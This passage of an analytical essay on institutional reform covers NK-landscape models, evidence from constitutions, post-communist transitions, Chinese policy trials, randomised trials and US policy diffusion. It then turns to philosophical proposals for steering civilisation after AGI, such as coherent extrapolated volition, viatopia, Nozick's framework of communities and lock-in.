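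Each provision seems to prepare the way for the next, and Rutherford and colleagues advise campaigners for new rights to proceed in steps. But the order also partly reflects the age of the provisions. A provision's rank has a correlation of 0.69 with the year when a country first adopted it, and no country could copy a right that nobody had yet written down. Countries were also nearly three times as likely to adopt a provision when they first wrote a constitution as to add it by amendment. Much constitutional change therefore involves many provisions at once, which may let a society cross a valley without noticing it.

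Countries can easily borrow parts of one another's constitutions, which is some evidence against very strong interdependence between the parts. *The Cultural Evolution of National Constitutions* (Rockmore, Fang and colleagues, 2017) traces legal ideas through 591 constitutions written between 1789 and 2008, and describes the constitutions as recombinations of parts from earlier ones. If every provision worked only with the rest of the original document, drafters would have had good reason to copy whole constitutions or none. However, a country can copy the text of another's bill of rights and still lack the courts that make it effective, and the study did not measure how well any provision worked.

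### Valleys in national income

None of this research follows a society through a large change. The end of communism in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union is a rare chance to do so, because more than twenty countries replaced their systems of prices, property and government within a few years. Output fell in all of them. By official figures, Poland, which freed most of its prices at once in 1990, lost less than a fifth of its output and had recovered by about 1996. Russia lost around 40%, and its output was still near its lowest point in 1998.

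The falls in output fit the idea of a valley. Firms stopped getting instructions from planners before they had banks, contract law or experienced managers to replace them. On this account, a country that changed everything quickly should have spent less time in the mixed state, as Poland did. But Uzbekistan reformed slowly and lost only about a fifth of its output, much less than Russia, so speed can't be the whole explanation.

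The losses also had causes that have little to do with how institutions fit together. Trade among the communist countries collapsed, some of the new states were at war, and part of the lost output had consisted of weapons and poor-quality goods that nobody would have bought at market prices. The countries that reformed fastest also often began with better prospects, such as being close to Western European markets. The losses were real for the people who lived through them, but nobody can say how much came from passing through a mixed system.

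Incomes also dip around the time countries become democracies, but mostly before the change of government. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu et al., 2019) estimates that democratisation raises income per person by about 20% over 25 years, and a graph of its data looks like a valley with a higher peak on the far side. However, dictators tend to fall during economic crises, so the crisis is better seen as a cause of the reform than as a result of it. Measuring the gain from the bottom of the dip would also credit democracy with a recovery that might have happened anyway.

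### How the scale changes the answer

The evidence for interdependence is strongest for the details of individual programmes. Local peaks matter least there, because a job agency or a school can change two details at once and reverse the changes if the result is bad. For national economies, where a mistake could do harm for a generation, the evidence is a disputed comparison of about twenty countries and some transitions with too many possible causes to separate. There are no measurements for societies unlike any that have existed.

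A society could have rugged programmes and still be fairly easy to improve. If textbooks interact with teachers' pay but hardly at all with bankruptcy law, schools and company law are separate blocks, as in the easier NK landscapes. Programme evaluations can't show whether this is so, because they test changes to one programme while the rest of the society stays the same. Hall and Gingerich's study directly examines a link between two large blocks, and their figures are consistent with a link strong enough to create a second peak or one too weak to matter.

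The inferred landscapes have a few broad regions instead of tens of thousands of scattered peaks, which suggests that the landscape of real institutions is much less rugged than one built from random numbers. That fits the moderately rugged landscape on which, according to Wiens, an ideal could be a useful guide. But Vivalt's figures cast doubt on whether people can judge even nearby changes with much confidence. The neighbourhood they can judge well may therefore be smaller than Gaus supposed. Reformers who have given up on distant ideals would still need to test the improvements that seem obvious to them.

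## What policy experiments have taught governments

If people often misjudge even small reforms, governments could learn more by trying different policies in different places. Barrett suggested this in 2020 as an alternative to pursuing an ideal, and later developed the idea with another philosopher, Allen Buchanan. In *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World* (2023), they argue that experiments can show people both how to achieve a goal and whether it is worth pursuing. For example, a town might shorten the working week to create jobs, then find that residents value the free time more than the jobs.

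Barrett and Buchanan also name four problems with experiments. An experiment may not produce relevant information. People may never run the experiments they would learn most from, a problem Barrett and Buchanan call selection bias. People may fail to put the results to good use, and the experiment may carry unacceptable risks. Injustice can worsen all four problems, and in a severely unjust society experiments might do more harm than good. Governments have been experimenting for decades, so researchers can check how serious these problems are in practice.

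### Trial sites in China

China has run one of the largest programmes of policy experiments in the world. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls it "experimentation under hierarchy". A ministry in Beijing publishes guidelines for a new policy, and a few places volunteer or are picked by the ministry to try it. Each local government writes its own plan. The central government then decides whether to extend the policy, often after several rounds. This is called moving "from point to surface". The Communist Party first worked this way in the 1940s, when it introduced land reform region by region because it couldn't carry out the reform everywhere at once. Heilmann thinks the system depends on a central leadership that protects local initiative, picks out the lessons that apply elsewhere and keeps the regions from diverging.

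In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments between 1980 and 2020. The average experiment lasted 2.25 years. They report that about 54% became national policy, although their separate figures for policies with and without a planned national timetable imply about 44%. Officials rarely cancel a failed experiment openly, so most of the others just stopped spreading.

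The commission that oversees many of the experiments says sites should be representative of China. But in 81% of the experiments, the chosen sites were richer on average than the places left out, and in about half, the difference was too large to be explained by chance. For example, the 2011 trial of carbon trading took place in five cities and two provinces, all among the most developed in the country. The government extended the policy nationwide in 2021 after that single round.

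Ambition and favouritism explain part of this pattern. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were about 22% more likely to win promotion, and places joined more experiments when their leaders had better prospects of promotion. Ministers also favoured provinces where they had once worked, and a province that gained such a connection received about 29% more experiments from the ministry. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias toward richer sites to such conflicts of interest.

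Local officials also put extra effort into experiments, spending about 5% more on the policy area concerned. The increase was larger where leaders had more to gain from promotion. When the same policies became national, other local governments didn't raise their spending in this way.

The central government seems to have credited policies with some results that came from this effort or from luck. Wang and Yang looked at counties whose land income rose unexpectedly during an experiment because interest rates had changed and their terrain suited building. This income had nothing to do with whether the policy worked, but if a participating county's land income doubled for these reasons, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national.

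When policies became national, their effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller than at the trial sites. Some of this drop would occur even with well-run trials, because governments extend the policies with the best results, and the best results are often partly due to luck. Places that resembled the trial sites benefited more.

A reform of county finances shows how much the choice of trial sites can matter. It let provinces deal directly with counties instead of going through prefectures. The early sites were mostly richer counties, where the reform helped the economy, so evaluators would probably have recommended it for every county after the first two years. But poorer counties did worse under it, and Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out if the whole country had adopted it. The trial continued for more than ten rounds and came to include many poorer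 counties, and the government ended it in 2015 without making it national.

Wang and Yang don't judge whether China would have done better without experiments. Even a biased trial can reveal that a policy is disastrous while only a few places have it. But readers of the results need to know how officials chose the sites and how much extra money they spent there.

### Whether small reforms have lasting effects

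A government could avoid the bias toward rich places by choosing sites or participants at random. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson argues in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023) that even randomised trials rarely identify reforms that change much. She reviews more than fifty years of criminal justice trials of job training, therapy, boot camps, intensive probation, housing vouchers and many other measures. Most of the measures had little or no lasting effect, and those that succeeded once usually failed when researchers tested them elsewhere.

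Stevenson thinks stabilising forces usually return people to the path they were already on. A prisoner might finish a training course, for example, and then go back to the same neighbourhood with the same debts and a criminal record. Small changes also rarely set off a series of larger ones. The sociologist Peter Rossi made a similar argument in the 1980s. His "Iron Law of Evaluation" holds that researchers assessing a large social programme should expect to find a net effect of zero.

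The landscape models leave these forces out. A simulated society that changes one feature keeps the change until its next move, whereas a real reform may fade even if nobody repeals it. If Stevenson is right, these forces can keep a society where it is even when no valley blocks its way.

One objection to her argument is that small trials can miss real effects. In an example Stevenson uses to explain statistical significance, 100 people enter a drug programme and 100 others don't. If the programme cuts the share who later fail a drug test from 24% to 16%, a trial of this size has only about a 30% chance of a statistically significant result. However, many small trials should still show such an effect on average. The objection is therefore stronger against a verdict on a single programme than against a survey of fifty years of trials.

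The results may also reflect the kinds of programme researchers have tested. *Manzi's Uncontrolled* (Collins, 2015) reviews a book by James Manzi that surveys randomised trials across the social sciences. Manzi agrees that most programmes fail, but finds that attempts to improve people's behaviour or skills fail more often than changes to their incentives or surroundings. The anti-poverty programme that worked in five of six countries may have succeeded because it changed several of a household's circumstances at once.

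A reform can also be worthwhile without lasting effects. A housing voucher gives someone a home while it lasts, even if nothing else in their life changes. Stevenson accepts this, and suggests that reformers could concentrate on measures with immediate benefits. She limits her main claim to the narrow reforms that randomised trials can test. She thinks the claim applies outside criminal justice, but doesn't object to readers who apply it only there.

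Even a correct result may not hold elsewhere. Manzi argues that if a vaccine works in a trial in Norfolk, Virginia, doctors can be fairly confident that it will work in other cities. But a literacy programme's success may depend on the pupils' incomes, the teachers' qualifications, the other schools nearby and the local economy. Those conditions may also have changed ten years later. Manzi therefore wants governments to test promising programmes repeatedly, in each place where they might use them.

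### Experiments that nobody runs

In 1932, the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. But if every state can copy the results of an experiment, each has a reason to let another state run it. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models this problem and finds that this incentive affects which policies states test as well as how many.

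The model has two districts, which may want different versions of a policy, such as a health reform with more or less redistribution. Each district chooses a version and then decides whether to pay for an experiment that might improve it. Once both have seen the results, each either keeps its own version or adopts the other's. A district's payoff is:

payoff = I − c(y − t) − Jk

I is 1 if the version the district ends up with has proved successful, and 0 if not. The versions lie along a line, where y is the position of the version the district uses and t is the position it would like best. The function c gives the district's loss from the distance between y and t. J is 1 if the district ran an experiment and 0 if it didn't, and k is the cost of the experiment.

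As an invented example, suppose both districts want the same version, an experiment has a 50% chance of success, and k is 0.3. If one district experiments, the other can expect a payoff of 0.5 by waiting to copy it. If the second district experiments too, the chance of at least one success rises to 75%, but its own expected payoff falls to 0.45 after subtracting k, so it waits. Together the districts can then expect 0.7, compared with 0.9 if both had experimented.

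The temptation to wait is weaker when the districts want different things. With the same figures, if each would lose more than 0.2 by using the other's version, both do better by running their own experiments. Callander and Harstad show that districts with similar wishes therefore have a reason to make their policies less alike. Each chooses a version the other will dislike, even if that means moving away from its own favorite, so that the other gains less by waiting. The districts would do better overall if they tested versions that both could use.

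This result is theoretical and doesn't show that legislators actually choose policies to discourage imitation. If they do, a federation could appear to be running many different experiments while its members learn little from one another. Variety alone is therefore not a good measure of how well a group of societies is searching.

Callander and Harstad propose that the central government let districts experiment first and later impose one version on all of them. Each district then wants its own version to win, so it has more reason to experiment and to choose something the others could accept. The disadvantage is that some districts end up with a policy they like less than their own. In a 2015 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Callander says the process needs only a "clumsy central government" that can nudge the states in the same direction.

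China already has a contest of this kind, and its officials have responded by trying to make their trials look good. Wang and Yang suggest that such competition can lead to too many experiments, whereas a federation may have too few. Whoever judges the contest must also be able to tell whether a trial succeeded because the policy was good or because the trial was well funded.

Callander and Harstad cite a 2000 simulation by Ken Kollman, John Miller and Page that gives some support for letting many places search at once. In it, parallel local searches did better than one central search on moderately complex problems.

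Governments also avoid some informative experiments for political reasons. Chinese prefectures that had recently seen social or political unrest were much less likely to become trial sites, so the government had fewer chances to learn how its policies would work there. The number of new experiments also peaked at 76 in 2013 and had fallen by nearly half by 2020. Many ministries ran fewer experiments after taking direct control of their local offices, which Wang and Yang say explains part of the decline.

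The public may also object to randomised trials. *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* cites research with 5,873 participants in 16 studies. People often approved of giving everyone either of two untested policies but disapproved of a randomised trial to find out which was better, even when they had no reason to prefer either policy.

### Results that nobody uses

US city governments have had unusually good conditions for learning from experiments. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 cities. City departments had tested small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler reminder to pay a traffic fine. The changes were cheap, the evidence was local, and the staff who would use the results had helped design the trials. On average, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9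 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

Only 27% of the tested messages became part of the city's normal practice. The table compares groups of trials.

| Type of trial | Share of messages adopted |
|---|---|
| Negative result | 25% |
| Positive result, not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant result | 30% |
| City already sent a similar message | 67% |
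| City created the message for the trial | 12% |

The cities were almost as likely to adopt a message that had done worse than the old one as a message that had clearly done better. Of the 15 staff who said they remembered the results, 14 were right, so forgetting doesn't explain this. Adoption depended mainly on whether the city already had a routine for sending the message. Cities without one usually went back to sending nothing.

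DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities achieved about a third of the available improvement. They also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages. The employees wanted their leaders to make adoption a priority, and rated stronger evidence as one of the least helpful changes.

A simulated problem solver always accepts an improvement it finds, but the cities often didn't, even when the improvement was cheap and routine was the only obstacle. We could fit this into the landscape model by counting a new mailing as several changes, because it needs staff, money and a place in someone's schedule, and a new wording as only one. Reformers who want their results to last could therefore start with services that a government already provides.

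Larger programmes are adopted at similar rates. In a paper for the US National Academies, Linos cites a study of 41 trials funded by the American aid agency USAID. Fewer than a third of the trials led to large-scale programmes.

American states adopt one another's laws more readily, but not necessarily because the laws work. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) traced 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. Large and rich states were no more likely than others to try a policy first, so China's bias toward rich places isn't inevitable. Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had. This could be because states were learning from their neighbours, competing with them, or responding to similar needs.

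Since 2000, party control has been the best predictor of whether a state will adopt a policy that other states have adopted. In the 2010s, if the states that had adopted a policy were heavily concentrated under one party, the odds that another state under that party would adopt it were about 1.9 times as high as if there were no such pattern. The figure was about 1.5 for a similar concentration among nearby states. Differences in public opinion don't explain the link with party control, which hardly changed when DellaVigna and Kim accounted for voters' views and migration between states.

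Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, is an example. The Affordable Care Act let states extend it to more people. Until 2016, the federal government paid the full cost of covering those who became eligible, and it paid at least 90% after that. Republican-leaning states accepted the expansion later or not at all, even though a larger share of their residents would have benefited. When Medicaid began in 1966, a state's voting pattern had not predicted how soon it joined.

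DellaVigna and Kim can't say directly whether states copy what works, because nobody has measured the effects of most of these policies. Among a smaller group that economists had evaluated, party control became more important in the adoption of both effective and ineffective policies. A state may still have good reason to copy a political ally, since the two may agree on what a policy is for. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2024) gives the examples of Democratic states copying one another on cannabis and Republican states copying one another on voter identification. Disagreements over these policies are partly about values, which no trial could settle.

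But a state that ignores its opponents' successes also misses some policies it would like. Gaus hoped an Open Society would reduce this kind of isolation. Grumbach, in *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers*, found that state policies have grown further apart since the 1970s. The states therefore have more varied examples to learn from, but they seem less willing to learn from the other party.

### Consent and fairness

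A state's policy experiment may be safe for the rest of the country, as Brandeis argued, but it can still hurt the state's own residents. Patients in medical trials are normally told the risks, choose whether to take part and can leave later. A city that tries a new tax or policing method can't offer residents that choice, because the policy covers everyone in the city. Residents who object would have to move, which many can't afford to do.

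A vote is the nearest substitute for individual consent. Brandeis wrote that a state could experiment if its citizens chose to. But a majority can vote for an experiment whose risks fall mainly on other people, such as prisoners, immigrants or a poor neighbourhood. A fair procedure would give those most at risk a stronger say than an ordinary vote does. A government could also limit the harm by choosing policies it can reverse, compensating people who lose, and announcing in advance which results would lead it to end the experiment.

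A government still has these duties if it avoids experiments. Suppose a minister is unsure whether a new benefit system will leave some families without money. If she introduces it everywhere at once, every family bears the risk, none of them has agreed to it, and there is no comparison group to reveal the harm early. She would expose fewer people and learn more from a trial in a few towns. The people who objected to randomised trials in the 16 studies may not have seen the untested national policy as an experiment.

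Leaving people out of an experiment can also be unfair, because they may have no influence on its conclusions. China's poorer regions avoided the risks of many trials, but they later had to live under policies tested mainly in richer places, and they benefited less.

Barrett and Buchanan advise reformers to reduce the injustices that make experiments unreliable. If powerful people decide what to test, who bears the risk and which results count, a society may learn mainly how to serve them. This advice is partly circular, because reformers would have to reduce those injustices before they could fully rely on experiments to learn how. It is most useful where the remedy is already clear, such as when a government could publish results it now keeps secret.

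### One policy at a time

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one policy at a time. The American cities tested the wording of messages, the states passed individual laws, and most of the Chinese experiments covered a single policy area. This limits what governments can learn on a rugged landscape, even if every trial is well designed.

Suppose that in the invented country with banks but no land register or courts, one province tries a register and another tries courts. Both end up worse off. The trials are accurate, but a government that relied on them would drop both reforms, even though a province that tried them together would have reached the ideal. Governments therefore have to test some reforms in combination, as Nadel and Pritchett's simulated job agency did.

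China's experimental zones came closer than the other experiments in this record to testing a whole system. The central government gave places such as Shenzhen and the Pudong district of Shanghai broad powers to try packages of economic policies. Wang and Yang point out that the zones were meant to explore combinations of policies, not to measure the effect of any one. A successful zone can therefore show that a package works in one place, but not which parts of it were necessary.

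The zones also remained inside a larger system that didn't change, with the same ruling party, army and currency as the rest of China. Shenzhen borders Hong Kong, and it could attract workers and investment partly because its rules were more favourable than those elsewhere. That advantage disappears once every other region adopts the same rules, so even a very successful zone is uncertain evidence of how a whole country would fare under them.

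Stevenson doubts that anyone can test a systemic reform before adopting it, which leaves reformers to rely on disputed theories. Manzi would let local governments test a wider range of rules than most do now, including some that restrict personal freedom, because he thinks people know too little to settle such questions for a whole nation. But a trial of a complete social order would need its own courts, economy and political system, and it would have to last long enough for children raised in it to run it.

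## What the models imply for civilization after AGI

A society may not have generations to run such a trial. Several large companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They then hope to build superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human abilities in every field. Some philosophers expect these systems to change institutions faster than anything before them, and perhaps permanently, but disagree about how a civilization should handle the change. Nobody has been through a change like this, so they rely almost entirely on argument.

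### An ideal that AI helps to find

Gaus doubted that people could know enough about an ideal society to use it as a guide, but a superintelligent adviser might know more. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed that a powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called these wishes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Nobody would have to describe the ideal society beforehand. The AI would predict how people's wishes would change as they learned and reflected, and act cautiously where its predictions were uncertain.

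Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that excellent futures are so rare that a civilization is unlikely to find one without aiming at it. If they are right, the proposal is attractive.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) rejects what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would come to agree on one set of values. Most of its authors work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They compare the axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace with a different one and still have a consistent geometry. AI researchers could likewise start from the assumption that people will go on disagreeing.

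People in some cultures think fairness requires equal shares, while others distribute goods by need, effort or rank. If no amount of reflection would settle this disagreement, each group has its own landscape with its own ideal. An AI searching for better societies would have to favour one of these ideals, and its developers could present that choice as a discovery.

Leibo and colleagues note that many disagreements have survived better education and more information. This is weak evidence about what people would conclude after far more reflection than anyone has done. But in *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) also consider it unlikely that most people will both identify what is good and be motivated to pursue it. An AI that found the ideal might therefore have to impose it on people who didn't want it.

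### A waystation instead of a destination

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill proposes aiming for a society that is well placed to find a good future but hasn't chosen one yet. He calls this a viatopia, and defines it as a state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. We can aim for it without knowing which future is best, much as a teenager can see the value of an education without knowing what career they want.

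MacAskill rejects blueprints because earlier generations were just as confident in theirs, and many of those blueprints now look horrifying. But he also thinks the problem-solving strategy is too weak for the arrival of superintelligence, because many large problems would come at once and reformers would need a way to rank them. A government might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to improve security and international coordination. If it always chose the most immediate gain, it would speed up, whatever the effect on later generations.

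A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people want, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. One version is the "long reflection" that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed, a secure period in which people work out what the best society would be.

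In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) recommend that people who care about the distant future follow Barrett's approach of making institutions better at improving themselves. They also cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe cycles in which inclusive economic institutions lead to inclusive political ones, which then strengthen the economic ones. If such cycles are common, a modest improvement now could have large effects later, even if nobody foresees the details.

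It is hard to tell whether a society is "on track" because that depends on where it will end up. Parents know what an education does for teenagers because millions of teenagers have had one, but nobody has seen a civilization leave a waystation. Some of the goods on MacAskill's list could also lead to a bad future as easily as to a good one, since advanced technology, for example, would help a dictator who wanted to end the search for better societies.

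MacAskill's conditions also conflict to some extent. He wants to preserve many options, but he also wants a viatopia's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Someone must then have the power to stop a group that has finished reflecting and wants to act. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, criticises him for wanting a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could become the main obstacle to improvement.

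A long reflection may also require a sacrifice like the one in The Choice. If slower development delayed a cure by twenty years, the patients who died in the meantime would have lost a fairly certain benefit for the sake of an uncertain future.

### Many societies side by side

A civilization could instead let people try many ways of life at once. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic account of this in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He began with a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world into existence and live in it, but everyone you imagine can do the same. If you imagine a kingdom where everyone serves you, your subjects can leave for an identical kingdom without you. A world is stable only if none of its members would rather live in another world that could keep its own members.

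Real people can't create worlds, so Nozick proposed the nearest practical equivalent, a framework of communities that people join voluntarily and may leave. A community could abolish private property or require daily prayer, but it couldn't impose its rules on outsiders. Nozick thought people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all. He also thought society was too complex for anyone to design the best community in advance. People would have to try many communities and abandon those nobody wanted to live in.

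This form of search doesn't require anyone to judge a distant society before it exists. The people who live in a community find out what it is like, and others can watch. Nozick recognised that the search would work less well in reality than in his thought experiment, and AGI could make each of the main problems easier or much harder.

Leaving a community can be hard because moving is expensive, people have families, and the community may hide the alternatives from its members. Great wealth could pay for the moves. But a digital mind could leave only if another community agreed to run it on its computers. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which people own digital minds as they own software today. Those minds would have no right to leave.

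**Children.** Nozick thought children should learn about other communities, but he saw that some parents would want to prevent this. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with advanced technology might go further and engineer their descendants to be highly satisfied with mediocre lives. Few of those descendants would emigrate, so low emigration would no longer be evidence that a community was good.

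**Conquest.** Nozick wanted a central authority to stop communities from invading one another. It would need to be stronger than the strongest community, and someone would have to restrain it. AGI could make this harder by letting one community grow much faster than the rest. Suppose one community's economy doubled every year while the others took ten years to double. After a decade, its economy would have grown 1,024-fold and theirs twofold. The faster-growing community might not even need to invade. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if whoever arrives first can claim the resources of space, a very small group could control most of them.

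Leibo and colleagues describe a patchwork of communities that are much less separate than Nozick's. Members of different communities live side by side and make demands on outsiders. For example, a religious baker may refuse to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmentalists lobby for laws that bind everyone. In their view, practical arrangements for handling conflict, such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, hold such a society together. They would similarly divide authority over AI among users, developers, platforms and regulators, so that no group could dominate the rest.

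Unlike Nozick's framework, the patchwork described by Leibo and colleagues has the advantage of not depending on people being able to leave. It is also close to Gaus's Open Society, where groups learn from opponents they live beside. But some decisions affect everyone, however many communities there are. If one community builds an AI that nobody can control, the others can't opt out of the result. Leibo and colleagues accept that preventing this would require joint action, and that each group would be tempted to leave it to the others.

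### Why excellent futures might be rare

How much a civilization should risk to reach the ideal depends on how much worse the alternatives are. Moorhouse and MacAskill think they could be much worse. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in freedom and happiness, without war, on an Earth where nature has recovered. This society might lack most of the value it could have had, even though most people would probably consider it close to ideal. Its people might treat digital minds badly, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. They might also be wrong about whether only happiness matters or friendship and knowledge matter more, and so pursue the wrong things.

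Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a model in which a future's value is the product of several factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. Their published figures fit a model with five factors:

V = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × f₅

The table adds the median and the percentages, which follow from the same formula.

| Future | Value | Share of the best feasible future's value |
|---|---|---|
| Best feasible (better than 99.9% of futures) | 0.48 | 100% |
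| Better than 75% of futures | 0.034 | 7% |
| Average | 0.031 | 6.5% |
| Median | 0.009 | 2% |

Only about 1.5% of futures in this model have at least half the value of the best feasible one. If a hundred communities each drew a future independently, their average value would still be around 6.5% of the best feasible value, but the best community would typically achieve more than half of it. A patchwork of communities would therefore achieve much more if people could recognise the best one and copy it, though they might not agree on which one it was.

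The model is only an illustration, and its results depend on the number of factors. With two factors, the average future would be worth about 26% of the best feasible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill also rely on a more general argument about moral theories. If value rises in proportion to resources, a perfect society that stayed in our galaxy would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because a civilization could affect some 20 billion galaxies. Someone who thinks one galaxy of happy and free people would be nearly as good as possible can reject this argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that few views of that kind hold up under examination.

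Excellent futures could be rare without the landscape being rugged. In the five-factor model, improving any one factor raises the total whatever the others are, so there is a single peak. Problem solvers would miss it only if they couldn't recognise a flaw. For example, people who think digital minds have no moral importance will never treat the suffering of those minds as a problem to solve. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument therefore supports moral reflection more directly than accepting losses to reach a distant ideal.

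*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, objects that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing. Such futures matter for the order of reforms because spreading through space multiplies a civilization's net good or harm. A civilization where life is bad on balance should improve its treatment of the beings it has before it creates many more.

### Two lotteries with worse losing tickets

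The 2026 simulation by Hankins and colleagues allows a rough calculation of how rarity affects the choice of strategy. When some states were unreachable, 31% of problem solvers and 67% of ideal-oriented societies reached the ideal. The table compares the original results with a case in which every society that falls short gets only 5% of the ideal's value, a little less than the average future is worth in the five-factor model.

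| Value of falling short | Problem-solving average | Ideal-oriented average |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (problem-solving), 37% (ideal-oriented) | 0.31 × 100 + 0.69 × 56 ≈ 70 | 0.67 × 100 + 0.33 × 37 ≈ 79 |
| 5% for both | 0.31 × 100 + 0.69 × 5 ≈ 34 | 0.67 × 100 + 0.33 × 5 ≈ 69 |

The ideal-oriented strategy's lead grows from nine points to about 34. The change needn't affect the routes societies take, because both rules depend only on which state is better, not by how much.

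However, the simulated societies always know where the ideal is. Suppose a real one is right about this with probability q, and never reaches the true ideal if it is wrong. If all failures are equally bad, the better strategy is simply the one more likely to succeed, so the ideal-oriented society needs:

0.67q > 0.31

This means q must be above 46%. With the original values, if societies with a mistaken ideal ended up at 37%, q would have to be above about 77%. A society that believes excellent futures are rare therefore needs less confidence in an ideal before pursuing it.

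The same belief makes that confidence harder to justify. If the ideal depends on five questions, and an AI adviser has an independent 80% chance of answering each correctly, it has a 33% chance of getting all five right. It would need about an 86% chance on each question to reach the threshold. If a mistaken ideal leads to a disaster worth −50, while all other failures are still worth 5, q has to be above 71%.

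The 31% figure for problem solvers also comes from a small grid with at most nineteen peaks. If problem solvers had only a 1% chance of finding the ideal on a much larger landscape, an ideal-oriented society would do better with a q of just 1.5%. This assumes that a society with the right ideal would still have a 67% chance of reaching it, which is doubtful on a longer route with more obstacles.

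A waystation could be better than either strategy if it improved the society's knowledge. Suppose q is 30% now and would be 60% after a period of reflection, and every failure is worth 5. The society's best choice now is to solve problems, which yields 34 on average. After reflecting, it could pursue the ideal, which would yield 43 on average. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of one in the meantime is less than about 20%. Defenders of a long reflection therefore have to argue both that people would learn a great deal and that the period would be fairly safe.

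All these figures depend on whether 5% is a reasonable value for a future that falls short of the ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future as worth 5% of the ideal if it is as good as a gamble with a 5% chance of the ideal and a 95% chance of extinction. Someone who would refuse to exchange a free and happy society for a 10% chance of the ideal and a 90% chance of extinction values that society at more than 5% of the ideal.

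### Seeing farther

AGI could let a society judge arrangements now outside its neighbourhood. The hypothetical analysts, whose predictions were each 90% reliable, had a better than even chance of being entirely right about packages of up to three reforms. If an AI cut their errors tenfold, making each prediction 99% reliable, that would hold for packages of up to eleven reforms, almost four times as many.

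There are reasons to expect a smaller gain. Earlier tests showed that simulated citizens are hardest to check where a society differs most from existing ones. AGI would also introduce institutions that nobody has experience of, such as courts for digital minds, so the societies worth considering would differ even more from today's. Better predictions also wouldn't settle moral questions. Even if an AI predicted every effect of a policy, people might remain as divided as before about whether happiness matters more than freedom.

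Even a very accurate adviser would be hard to trust about large changes. People could check its predictions about small reforms by trying them, but they would have to take its judgement of a very different society mostly on faith. A good record on small reforms would be some evidence that this judgement was sound, but weaker evidence if the adviser or its owner had something to gain from the larger change.

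Schmidt and Barrett add an argument for wide participation. If questions about the distant future are so hard that experts are hardly better at answering them than anyone else, a society loses little expertise by consulting a diverse group. An AI that was much better at answering them would weaken this argument.

### Keeping up with the landscape

AI could also speed up the search, for example by drafting a law and modeling its effects in a day. But new technology would make the landscape change faster too, and reformers would gain only if their search sped up more than those changes did.

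Suppose an ideal has a 2% chance each year of losing its place to another social state, and a society needs twenty years to reach it. The ideal has about a 67% chance of lasting that long. If faster change in the landscape raises the annual risk to 20%, the chance falls to about 1%. If the society also moves ten times as fast and arrives in two years, the chance rises to 64%.

Some parts of the search can't speed up this much. Testing a new way to bring up children would still take as long as the children take to grow up. The average Chinese policy experiment lasted 2.25 years. If technology changed ten times as fast, an experiment of that length would span as much technological change as more than two decades do today, and its result could be out of date before anyone used it.

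Faster changes in the landscape are worse for people who accept losses to pursue a fixed ideal than for problem solvers, who at least benefit from their gains in the meantime. A civilization could also slow these changes by delaying some technologies, as MacAskill suggests in his example of the government. This would give experiments time to finish, but it would work only if other countries slowed down too.

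### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In the simulation, a society that gets stuck stays stuck forever. This exaggerates how stuck present-day countries are, since they get new chances when leaders die, opinions change or governments fall. AGI could make the assumption more realistic by causing lock-in.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that extinction is not the only event within our lifetimes with predictable effects on the very distant future. His summary of the paper, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, lists others that could have extremely lasting effects, including institutions that AGI enforces, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, and technology that lets people design new beings or permanently change themselves. He isn't very confident that these will happen, but thinks they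 are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

The first two are easiest to connect to existing institutions. Dictators today depend on officials and soldiers who may disobey, and they eventually die. Schmidt and Barrett cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who worries that AI surveillance and life extension could help dictators keep power for a very long time. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. If an AI enforced a constitution exactly as its drafters understood it, people might be unable to change it even if everyone came to regret it.

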